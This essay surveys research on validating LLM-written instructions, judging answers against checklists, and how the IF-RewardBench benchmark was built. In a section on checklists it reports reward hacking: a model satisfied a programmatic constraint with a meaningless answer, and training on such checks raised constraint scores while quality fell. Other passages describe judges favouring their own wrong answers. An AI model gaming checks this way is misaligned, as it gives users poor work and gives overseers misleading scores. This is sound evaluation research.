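Implicit conflicts still seem difficult to detect. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports that strong models often overlook a clash between a user's earlier requirements and a new one when one of them is only implied. For example, a manager might mention that most residents read only Polish, then ask several messages later for the notice in English. No two stated constraints contradict each other. Training on examples of such conflicts improved detection, which suggests that a general model with a simple prompt is not the best available validator for conversations.

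Whether a model points out an ambiguity depends largely on whether the developer asks about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested models on ambiguous and unambiguous questions. The models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but when simply given the question, they overwhelmingly answered without asking what the user meant. In programming, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that models fill gaps in a requirement with silent assumptions and then produce code that doesn't do what the user intended. Success rates fell sharply for every model when the requirement was ambiguous, and recovered most of the way when the models received answers to the right clarifying questions.

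Models also often fail to mention contradictions. When He and colleagues gave models instructions containing one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in only 45%. A developer therefore can't treat an answer that mentions no problem as evidence that the instruction was sound.

The clearest result on infeasibility comes from engineering. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, asked 12 models about beams and spinning disks with loads or speeds just above or below the point of failure. Three models accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond collapse, although they calculated the limit precisely when asked for it separately. In many of the replies that accepted a design, the model also stated that the design exceeded the limit. When asked only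 whether a design was feasible, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all of the impossible new designs and none of the feasible ones.

This is good evidence for making feasibility a separate question. It is weaker evidence about writing tasks, because a model can calculate a beam's limit from the numbers it is given, and the missing phone number is a different kind of problem. *CrowdDirector* (2026), which describes a system that turns written directions into crowd simulations, is a closer comparison. It compared a model's opinion of whether a direction was feasible with a check against the objects in the scene. The check agreed with people more closely, because the model tended to accept directions that read sensibly but named something that wasn't there. "End with the caretaker's phone number" reads sensibly too, so a validator should probably list the facts that each constraint needs and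 check that each one is in the text.

### What a filter leaves behind

A validator's usefulness depends on how many of the instructions are faulty to begin with. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 instructions, 100 of them faulty, and the validator catches 90% of the faulty ones but wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. It rejects 90 faulty instructions and 90 sound ones, leaving 820 instructions, 10 of them faulty. The share of faulty instructions drops from 10% to 1.2%, but half of the rejected instructions were sound.

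In general, if N is the number of instructions, q the share that are faulty, r the validator's recall and a its rate of false alarms, then:

faulty instructions left = N × q × (1 − r)

sound instructions lost = N × (1 − q) × a

The next table applies this to the same 1,000 instructions, using rates from ConInstruct. The last row comes from another experiment in the same paper, which prompted GPT-4o to look for conflicts and then either carry out the instruction or ask for clarification.

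| Validator | Faulty caught | Sound rejected | Faulty left in final set | Sound discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 10% | 10 of 820 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1, yes or no | 92% | 8% | 8 of 836 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, yes or no | 99% | 26% | 1 of 667 | 234 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no | 85% | 13% | 15 of 798 | 117 |
| GPT-4o, check and then act | 96% | 40% | 4 of 544 | 360 |

These results are probably optimistic, since real faults are more varied than those in ConInstruct. Even if the results held, R1's F1 would fall from about 92% to about 70% here, simply because only a tenth of the instructions are faulty.

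If half of the 1,000 instructions were faulty, the validator in the example would pass 500, of which 50 (10%) would be faulty. A second filter or a better generator would then be worth the money. If only 20 were faulty, the validator would discard 98 sound instructions to remove 18 faulty ones, and the developer might do better to have a person read everything it flags.

### One verdict or several questions

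Asking the model about contradiction, ambiguity and infeasibility separately shows the developer what to fix. The developer could then reject contradictions outright and send vague wording back for a rewrite. Asking for a single overall verdict takes less computation, but it doesn't identify the fault, and a model checking for several faults at once may examine only the most obvious.

The two GPT-4o rows in the table suggest that the validator should at least be limited to checking instructions. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 13% of sound instructions when asked the yes-or-no question, and 40% when it had to check the instruction and then act on it. The other three models that He and colleagues tested with the second prompt wrongly asked for clarification on 22% to 53% of sound instructions. The prompts differ in more than one way, so the extra task may not explain the whole increase.

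Each separate question is another chance to reject a sound instruction. If seven checks each wrongly reject 5% of sound instructions, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject about 30%. Real checks tend to make mistakes on the same instructions, so the actual loss would be smaller. The UTU Team doesn't report how many of the instructions it discarded were sound.

### Repair or rejection

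Rejecting a faulty instruction is simple, and it makes sense when new instructions are very easy to produce. Repair keeps more of the unusual ones. In the contradictory lift notice, only the minimum paragraph length has to change. Lowering it from 20 words to 15 lets three paragraphs fit within the 50-word limit. Repair also makes a false alarm less harmful, because a sound instruction is edited unnecessarily but stays in the set. After a repair, the developer has to update the checklist and validate the new version, because the change can introduce a fault.

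Choosing the largest compatible subset of constraints, as in ImpRIF, repairs an instruction without new text, but it may introduce a bias. For example, an instruction might set a limit of 50 words and also ask for three paragraphs of at least 20 words each and five safety steps of at least 15 words each. The word limit conflicts with both of the other constraints, which are compatible with each other, so the largest subset drops the word limit. Over thousands of instructions, this rule would tend to remove the tight constraints that force a writer to make choices.

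### An opinion or a trial

A developer can test an instruction by having several models attempt it instead of relying on a model's opinion. If one answer meets every constraint and a reliable program confirms it, the constraints can't contradict one another. This proof is missing when a developer builds the instruction from a simple request, because there is no finished article that already meets the constraints. The proof is weaker when a judge does the scoring, since a lenient judge may accept an 80-word notice as "about 50 words" and so approve a contradictory instruction.

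A failed trial is harder to interpret, since the instruction may be impossible or merely difficult. Suppose a model succeeds at a sound instruction once in eight attempts on average. A filter that allows one attempt will discard such instructions 87.5% of the time. With eight independent attempts, it will discard them 34% of the time, and with 32, about 1%. The UTU Team discarded instructions when R1's answer failed, which must have removed many hard but sound instructions along with the faulty ones. Using several models also makes the surviving instructions less likely to be those that happen to suit one model.

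Trials are poor at finding ambiguity because every model may write a notice that its judge considers brief. A developer can find more of it by comparing the answers. If one model writes 30 words and another writes 120, and both pass, the constraint should specify a word count. The developer can also find missing facts by looking for details that differ between answers, such as phone numbers.

The most efficient order is probably to test whatever programs can check, then ask a model about each remaining fault, and run trials only on the instructions the model flags. If the model wrongly flags an instruction as contradictory, one answer confirmed to satisfy it is enough to show the mistake.

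### Which sound instructions disappear

The 90 sound instructions lost out of 900 are more likely to be the difficult ones, because a model that can't find a solution can mistake a hard instruction for an impossible one. This makes the loss more serious than losing a random sample of the same size, which would hardly matter.

Yang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks what a requirements document should cover. The answer may have no more than 103 characters, must include a list sorted by length, and must contain a number of bold words that is neither prime nor even. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chose nine bold words but couldn't fit them in. After many attempts, its reasoning raised the possibility that the requirements conflicted and the task was impossible. A version of the same model trained on such problems identified one as another number that is neither prime nor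 even, which makes the task feasible. The original model might well have rejected this instruction if it had been used as a validator.

Tang and Qu measured this kind of loss directly in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), using grammar tests rather than instructions. Each item is a pair of sentences, one of which is supposed to be more acceptable. Many native speakers had judged each pair. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna acted as validators.

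When the validators chose the better sentence in each pair, they caught 9% to 20% of the English pairs whose labels people had rejected. A single human judge caught 47%. When the validators rated each sentence separately, they caught 38% to 52% but also flagged many more good pairs. These percentages are rough because the English data contain only 19 bad pairs.

The false alarms tended to be on harder pairs. Tang and Qu tested ten open models on the English and Quebec French pairs. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on those the main validator had flagged than on those it had accepted. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. A later experiment in Dutch gave a similar result.

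The ten models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and judging grammar differs from checking a set of constraints. But a validator that checks constraints could easily show the same tendency to reject items that models get wrong, whether or not the items are faulty. The ranking of the models barely changed in this study, so a test filtered this way may still show which model is better while overstating how good they all are.

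For a training set, the same loss removes the examples a model might have learned the most from. A developer can check for it by comparing rejected and accepted instructions, for instance by number of constraints and composition type. If the validator rejects nested Selections three times as often as simple lists of constraints, either the generator writes them badly or the validator can't follow them. Reading a few dozen of the rejected instructions should show which.

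## When one model both writes and checks the instructions

Suppose a generator adds this constraint to the request for a lift notice: "The lift will close for biweekly maintenance from Monday 2 March, so list every closing date in March." "Biweekly" can mean every two weeks or twice a week. A model that considered only the first meaning would miss the ambiguity. If the same model then acts as the validator, it will probably read the word the same way, arrive at a single list of dates (2, 16 and 30 March) and approve the instruction.

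This step may be circular, because the misreading that leads a model to write a faulty instruction can also lead it to approve that instruction. Wen and colleagues took this risk in IF-RewardBench by having DeepSeek-R1 validate its own instructions, although people checked them afterwards. The faults that get through are also likely to be similar. Unlike a careless validator, which misses faults of all kinds, a model checking its own work may keep missing the same kinds, which then build up in the dataset.

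### What shared misses cost

Take 100 faulty instructions and two checks that each catch 90% of them. If their misses are independent, the second check catches nine of the ten faults that the first one missed, and 1 survives. If both miss the same faults, 10 survive and the second check was a waste of money. Most real pairs fall somewhere between. If each check misses a share m of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then:

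share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m at 10%, a correlation of 0.5 leaves 5.5 faults out of 100.

Even unrelated checkers will miss some of the same faults, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose both checks always catch 80 of the 100 faults, and each has a 50% chance of catching each of the other 20. On average, each check still catches 90% of the faults, but both miss 5 of them.

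These figures assume that a check works equally well whoever wrote the instruction. If the circularity argument is right, that assumption is false. In the earlier example of 1,000 instructions, if the generator catches only half of its own faulty instructions, 50 remain, and 5.8% of the final set would be faulty instead of 1.2%.

Some pipelines require two models to approve each item. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate the data and kept only items that both Claude and GPT-4o approved. Requiring two approvals also discards more sound items, as does asking a validator several separate questions.

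### Slips and misreadings

The reply to the circularity argument is that checking can be easier than writing. A generator has to handle the task, the facts and several constraints at once, while a validator can look at one question at a time. For example, a model might ask for three paragraphs of at least 20 words each within a 50-word limit, but correctly answer 60 when asked for the minimum total length. *VeriHarness* (2026) adds that the same model can do better as a checker because it can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, look up or recalculate a specific claim, and follow a list of checks based on past failures.

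A fresh prompt may also help. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models fail to correct some errors in their own output that they correct when the errors come from outside. In one set of maths problems, models used 179.5% more words that signal a correction, such as "But" and "However", when the errors came from outside. Long reasoning in a separate prompt can find real faults, as DeepSeek-R1 did in ConInstruct, but GPT-4o had written those faults.

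Who is right depends on where the faults come from. If most are slips, which the model would recognise on a second look, self-validation should work well. If most come from a stable misreading or a gap in knowledge, the model repeats the mistake on a second look unless it has new information. Suppose 40 of 100 faults are misreadings that the model never notices, and each check catches 90% of the other 60. One check leaves 46 faults and a second leaves about 41, so further checks by the same model would remove almost none of the rest.

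A developer can estimate this mix by having the generator check instructions that people have found faulty, several times each in separate sessions. The generator will catch a slip in at least some sessions. If it approves a faulty instruction every time, it either shares the misreading or can't follow the instruction.

### How well models check their own work

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check answers to maths, logic and general knowledge problems. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Verifier gain was lowest when models checked their own answers and usually highest when they checked answers from another model family. In the two Qwen families where the team could compare models before and after reasoning training, the training made models better at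 solving problems but more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

The team suspects that reasoning models gain less from a separate check because they already check themselves while solving. Qwen3 models showed signs of self-checking in 96% of their outputs and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. A separate check may also help less when a reasoning model writes instructions, because the model has probably reviewed its draft before finishing, and any faults that reach the validator are ones it has already missed.

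*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the circularity argument more directly, using questions about medical images. Six small open models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh prompt that didn't identify which model had written the answer. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, even after the team accounted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced the answer itself. If a validator that misses 10% of other models' faults had the same bias, it would miss 20% to 49% of its own. Larger models working with text may do better, but the assumption that a generator catches only half of its own faults is plausible.

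When the models answered the question again with their first answer hidden, they still repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79% of cases. A narrower check worked better. The team had the model identify a visible difference between its answer and a rival one, then look for that difference in the image with both answers hidden. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones. For the maintenance notice, a similar check would be to have the model write down two possible readings of "biweekly" and compare the dates each one gives. That seems more likely to expose the fault than asking the model whether the instruction is clear.

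What the checker sees first also affects which errors it catches. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for programs. Tests written after a model had produced faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning seemed to make no difference. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that reasoning models tended to write more tests that accepted the faulty behaviour when they saw faulty code, but more useful tests when they saw a corrected version. A validator might therefore do better if it works out which branch of a Selection applies before it sees the generator's checklist.

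Models aren't always worst at spotting their own errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models check solutions to difficult maths problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors harder to spot than its own, so Gemini's errors may have been more convincing.

### Comparing the same model with another family

No study found so far directly compares a model checking its own complex instructions with a model from another family checking them. The closest is *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which covers code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts and planted five errors in each. Claude, in fresh sessions, and models from OpenAI and Google then looked for the errors.

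Given the same prompt, Claude had an average F1 of 28.6% and GPT-5.4 had 32.1%, but the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 27.0%. Claude did about as well in a fresh session (28.6%) as in the conversation where it had written the text (27.1%). A second round of review in that conversation lowered its score to 21.7%.

The models found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, but only 35 were the same. Together they found 85, while two Claude reviews found 64. This doesn't prove that using different models helped, because two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair.

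Song's counts give an estimated ρ of about 0.31 for Claude and GPT-5.4, 0.54 for one pair of Claude reviews and at least 0.35 for the other two pairs. If two checks each catch 90% of faults, both would miss about 4 faults in 100 at a correlation of 0.31 and about 6 at 0.54. On these figures, a second model family helps, but the two checks are still far from independent. The estimates are rough because Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and nobody had audited by hand the program that decided which findings counted.

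The experiment also has a limitation that favours self-validation. Claude planted the errors, so it could recognise them, at least when it wrote them. The circularity argument is about errors that the generator makes without recognising them. A fairer test would have people identify the errors a generator makes by accident, then compare how well the generator and an equally capable model from another family detect them.

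Even then, the second model might share the misreading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If most models have learned to read "biweekly" as every two weeks, adding more models won't reveal the ambiguity.

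### The consistency dilemma

A developer might prefer a generator that applies its ideas the same way when writing and checking. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured this kind of consistency and asked whether it correlates with reliability. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions from five benchmarks.

For each question, the model first named an underlying concept, such as Bayes' rule. It then produced something with a specified property, such as a valid example of the concept. In a second prompt, the same model judged whether the output had that property, or solved the question it had just written. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, then denied that the line had all of them. The 3,951 test instances covered 491 concepts.

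Some agreement happens by chance, so the scores are adjusted:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no test, where chance is 50%, agreement in 95% of cases gives a score of 0.90. The table shows averages across the ten models.

| Type of test | What the model produced | Adjusted agreement |
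|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | An edited question, which it then had to solve | 0.40 on one of two tests |
| Reasons | A right answer with a right reason | 0.66 |
| Reasons | A right answer with a wrong reason | 0.58 |
| Reasons | A wrong answer with a wrong reason | 0.79 |
| Reasons | A correct answer with an incomplete reason | −0.08 |
| Concepts | A valid example | 0.89 |
| Concepts | An invalid example | 0.67 |
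| Concepts | A list of true attributes | 0.78 |
| Concepts | A list of wrong attributes | 0.91 |
| Concepts | A list of true examples | 0.60 |
| Concepts | Something with a given property | 0.77 |

Models were fairly consistent about examples and attributes but much less consistent about whether a reason was complete. This is a bad sign for validation, which often depends on noticing that something is missing, such as the caretaker's phone number.

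Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared models' consistency with how often they repeated a set of clinical mistakes confirmed by physicians. Across 440 combinations of model and medical concept, models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of these mistakes, even after the analysis controlled for their medical exam scores. An increase of 0.1 in adjusted agreement was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

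A model can agree with itself because it was right both times or because it was wrong both times, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two. A model that wrote "biweekly" and then approved it would be perfectly consistent, even though the word can mean twice a week or every two weeks. So if a developer reports that a model approved 95% of its own instructions, the instructions may be good or the model may have missed their faults.

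The clinical result is a correlation between consistency and mistakes in one curated dataset, so it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. It rests largely on differences among ten models, because within a single model, agreement on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. The correlation also became much weaker without the test about incomplete reasons. A model that tends to answer "yes" might both agree with itself and overlook errors, and the researchers say more work is needed to separate this habit from real consistency.

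### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare their own answers with those of other models on maths, factual and coding problems with known solutions. Self-preference is legitimate when the judge's own answer is correct and the other is wrong, but harmful when the judge favours its own wrong answer over a correct one.

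When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were mostly correct. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but they tended to choose their own wrong answers over correct ones more often.

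Reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful part. On maths, Qwen2.5-32B chose its own wrong answer in 71% of such cases when it gave an immediate verdict and in 56% when it reasoned step by step. A version trained to reason at length did so in 35%, but it is a separate model with its own set of wrong answers, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole drop.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that such studies mistake confusion for bias. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also struggle to recognise the right solution, regardless of which model wrote the wrong one. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement.

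On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answer with an average probability of 54%, but this was only 20 percentage points above the control, and that figure comes from 20 problems. Half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the remaining bias in some cases and increased it in others, so the case for long reasoning as a remedy is weaker than Chen and colleagues suggest.

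This appears to conflict with the medical-image study, in which every model favoured its own errors, but the two studies may be measuring partly different things. A model's own errors fall on questions it finds hard, while other models' errors include some on questions it can answer easily. Jin and colleagues adjusted for each model's general leniency, which may not remove that difference, whereas Roytburg and colleagues compared wrong answers to the same question.

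Whatever the cause, a model is a poor checker of the instructions it got wrong, so the cause matters to a developer mainly for choosing a remedy. If the cause is a lack of ability, an equally weak model from another family will also check poorly, and hiding who wrote the instructions won't help.

### From judging answers to validating instructions

In most of these studies, the judge chooses between its own answer and a rival, whereas an instruction validator usually sees one instruction and decides whether to keep it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is closer to validation because its judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on each constraint separately. On IFEval, where a program supplies the correct verdict, 11 of 12 judges were more likely to pass a failed constraint in their own answers than in those of unrelated models,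 though the difference was statistically significant for only two. For one of these, Qwen3 235B, the rate was 30% higher. More reasoning effort did not reduce the bias. The bias was much smaller than when judges compared two answers directly, so the pairwise studies probably overstate how much authorship alone would affect a validator's decisions.

The validator also has a different task from a judge, which checks whether a particular answer meets a constraint. The validator must determine whether any answer could meet all the constraints, and whether careful readers would agree on what they mean. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with maths and logic puzzles, where a proposed solution can be much easier to test than to find, and least with questions that depend on knowledge. By analogy, a generator should be reasonably good at finding its own arithmetical contradictions.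 Proving that a complicated set of constraints has no solution is harder, because ruling out one answer doesn't rule out the others.

Self-validation looks weakest at catching ambiguity, because the model has to find a reading it missed when it wrote the instruction. Factual errors are almost as hard to catch. If the model has learned that Jupiter has five Galilean moons instead of four, it will set the wrong limit on the number of sentences and then confirm it. The prepared factual questions in ImpRIF guard against this.

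## Turning instructions into a scored test

An instruction that passes validation can't test anything by itself. To turn a request for a notice about the broken lift into a scored test, a developer also needs a checklist, an answer, and a way to decide whether the answer meets each item. Models being tested supply their own answers, but to test judges, the developer has to collect and label answers in advance.

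### Writing the checklist

For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues reused existing checklists where they could, had models draft the rest, and had people correct every checklist. The drafting prompt asks for every requirement, including the basic task. Each item must make sense on its own, and requirements that depend on each other go into a single item. The score depends on how finely a checklist divides the requirements. If "the heading is on its own line" and "the heading is in capital letters" are separate items, a notice without a heading loses two points instead of one.

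The team's guidelines for correcting checklists describe five faults. In a checklist for the lift notice, they could look like this:

- **Vague:** "Does the notice meet all the requirements?"
- **Missing:** no item about the heading
- **Outdated:** "Is the notice in English?", after the user has switched to Polish
- **Invented:** "Does the notice apologise?", which nobody requested
- **Misreported:** "Does it have fewer than 50 words?", when the limit is "no more than 50"

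If a generator also writes the checklist, its misreading of an instruction can make the scores wrong. For example, if it took "biweekly" to mean every two weeks, its checklist will wrongly fail a notice that lists two closing dates a week.

A checklist that omits the basic task can be nearly useless. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examines IFBench, a test that adds constraints to ordinary requests and uses programs to check only those constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a proper explanation, which three judge models rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the request also called for exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program gave this answer full credit, while the judges' average rating fell to 2.00. If the checklist had included the basic task, the answer would have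 met one item out of two.

This case fits a wider pattern. Among the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. Training small models on the same kind of check made the problem worse. Across five set-ups, it raised the average constraint score from 27% to 45% but lowered the quality rating from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

### Programs, judges and people

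| Scorer | Handles well | Handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Program | "Use no more than 50 words" | "Generate 10 titles, each no more than 8 words" |
| Judge | "Write about education" | "Use exactly 180 words" |
| People | "Write as the caretaker of a retirement home" | "Use no word more than five times in 180 words" |

A program counts words consistently, but it may count the wrong ones. An answer to Wen and colleagues' example request for titles might open with "Here are ten titles for your article about lifts". A simple program may treat that line as a title, count nine words in it, and fail a correct answer.

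An audit in *CAPITU* (2026), a test of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, suggests that checking programs fail good answers more often than they pass bad ones. A person rechecked 100 cases without seeing the programs' verdicts, and agreed with all 53 passes but overturned 8 of the 47 fails. Five of these errors occurred because the program required a minimum number of bullets that the prompt never mentioned. Two others occurred because the program treated "nos" as a forbidden pronoun meaning "us" when it meant "in the". A program repeats such mistakes on every run, so the best way to find them is to read some of the answers it fails.

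A model acting as a judge can recognise a title but may be poor at counting. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 820 answers to writing tasks, and 429 of them broke at least one constraint. GPT-4.1, as the judge, passed 347 of those 429. It tended to estimate word counts instead of counting the words.

The team then had GPT-4.1 split each instruction into constraints, write programs for those that code could check, and judge the rest itself. This version passed just 23 faulty answers and wrongly failed 18 of the 391 good ones. In all 23 cases, the model had altered the answer while passing it to the program, so the program checked the wrong text. A developer can avoid this by giving the program the original answer directly.

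The improvement would probably be smaller elsewhere, because eight of the ten types of constraint in this test suited programs and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. Using code also made a weaker model worse: GPT-4o-mini's F1 fell from 66.6% as an ordinary judge to 37.3% with code. It often tried to write programs for constraints on topic, and one of these programs only looked for the word "education". That check could fail an essay about schools and teachers, and it would pass a recipe that used the word once.

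More recent judges still miss failures. In *MCJudgeBench*, where people labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right label for 85.8% of 653 constraints, compared with 85.0% for a judge that approved everything. Gemini found failures that such a judge would miss, but its overall accuracy barely reflects this. Most judges labelled partly met constraints "yes" more often than "partial". Over five runs on the same answers, GPT-5.2 with reasoning also gave inconsistent verdicts on 14.7% of the constraints, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5.2%.

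People are still the best scorers when a constraint depends on social context. In IF-RewardBench, model judges fell furthest behind people on constraints about style and situation, such as writing in the role of a caretaker. But people are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. A program is faster and better suited to tasks like counting repeated words in a 180-word text.

### From 24,600 instructions to 842

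Wen and colleagues used all three kinds of scorer. Their final test contains about 3% of the instructions they started with.

| Stage | Instructions left | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | About 24,600 | Combined 14 existing benchmarks, real user requests and synthetic instructions |
| Filtering | 3,978 | Applied length rules, had models rate quality and complexity, chose a varied subset, then inspected it by hand |
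| Checklists | 2,459 | Drafted and corrected checklists, then balanced the number and kinds of constraint |
| Answers and labels | 842 | Collected answers, labelled them, and kept clear comparisons between them |

During the manual inspection, people removed instructions with unreasonable, ambiguous or inconsistent constraints. They also removed tasks that a text model can't do, such as generating an image, and those that require highly specialised knowledge.

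The team used 16 models to write answers, but all eight answers to any one instruction came from the same model, so differences in writing style were less likely to influence the comparisons. Programs supplied the first labels for instructions from three benchmarks that came with checking scripts. These instructions make up 218 of the final 842. For the rest, the team recruited 22 students and graduates. Two of them independently judged each answer, and an inspector reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the other answers.

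The two annotators agreed on 92% of the verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, using the same formula as the adjusted agreement in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. In a later review, annotators agreed with the final labels 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. But they could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to how well careful readers agree independently.

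### Ranking answers without weighing constraints

To test whether judges can rank answers, the team needed pairs in which one answer was clearly better. It ranked one answer above another only if it was no worse on every constraint and better on at least one, a relation called Pareto dominance. If *j* is 1 when an answer meets a constraint and 0 when it doesn't, answer A ranks above answer B when:

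*j*(A, *k*) ≥ *j*(B, *k*) for every constraint *k*, and *j*(A, *k*) > *j*(B, *k*) for at least one

Suppose notice A meets all four items on the lift checklist. Notice B is too long but meets the other three. Notice C is short enough but has no proper heading and leaves out the caretaker's phone number. A ranks above both B and C. The rule doesn't rank B against C, because B meets more items but C is better on length. The team therefore doesn't have to decide how many extra words matter as much as a missing phone number.

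People then reviewed each pair and removed it if both answers broke a constraint but the lower-ranked one came closer to meeting it, or if the lower-ranked answer was better in some other way, such as its writing. This left 9,145 pairs, or 71.2% of the original set.

Wen and colleagues don't explain step by step why only 842 of the 2,459 instructions survived. A likely reason is that for many instructions, all eight answers met the same constraints, which left nothing to rank. The agreement figures fit this explanation: if both annotators were about equally lenient, 92% agreement with a kappa of 0.67 implies that they initially marked about 86% of constraints as met, compared with 74.6% in the final set. The test therefore seems to over-represent instructions on which a model's answers vary, and a judge might do better or worse on a more typical sample.

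### How well the judges did

The team tested judges with and without a checklist. With a checklist, a judge decided whether an answer met each item, and the score was the share of items met. Without one, general models compared answers in pairs, while most of the dedicated reward models, which are trained specifically to score answers, gave each answer a score.

The main measure is the Kendall correlation between the judge's ranking and the ranking based on human-reviewed labels. If there are no ties, it is:

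Kendall correlation = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A judge that orders eight pairs correctly and two incorrectly scores 0.6. Random ordering scores about 0, and a completely reversed ranking scores −1. The team used a version called tau-b, which adjusts for ties. If we ignore ties, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.609 means it ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly. People scored 0.755, which means they ordered about 88% correctly.

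| Judge | F1 for met constraints | F1 for broken constraints | Ranking with a checklist | Ranking without a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
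| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |

The judges differ most in how well they detect broken constraints. About three quarters of the constraints are met, so a judge that approved everything would have an F1 of roughly 0.85 for met constraints, about the same as Qwen3-32B's, but an F1 of 0 for broken ones.

The human score comes from a new group that followed the original procedure, with two annotators per answer and an inspector. One person working alone would probably score lower. The published rules for people and models also differ slightly. The model judges' prompt accepts a length within 10% of a target such as "200 words", but the annotators' guidelines say to fail an answer for any error and don't mention this allowance. Unless the annotators' worked examples covered the allowance, some judges may have lost credit for following their prompt.

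Reasoning helped the judges. GLM-4.6's score with a checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284 without reasoning, and rose to 0.484 with a majority vote over seven attempts. Chains and Selections were harder to judge than simpler combinations of constraints.

In the 50 instructions from IHEval, the developer's standing instructions take priority over the user's request. Of the 16 judges tested on these without a checklist, 14 ranked the answers worse than chance, mostly because they preferred answers that obeyed the user. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474.

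For some uses, large differences between judges have only a small effect. In a separate experiment with 300 new instructions, Wen and colleagues had judges choose the best of eight answers. With checklists, the answers that Gemini 3 Flash chose met 85.1% of the constraints on average, compared with 80.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The two models' ranking scores in IF-RewardBench were much further apart, at 0.572 and 0.094.

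### DeepSeek models on both sides of the test

DeepSeek-R1 wrote and validated 100 synthetic instructions, all single-turn, which make up about a quarter of the 393 single-turn instructions. A later version, R1-0528, wrote the answers to 50 instructions. The judges being tested included DeepSeek-V3.2 and a reward model built on a Qwen model trained on R1's output.

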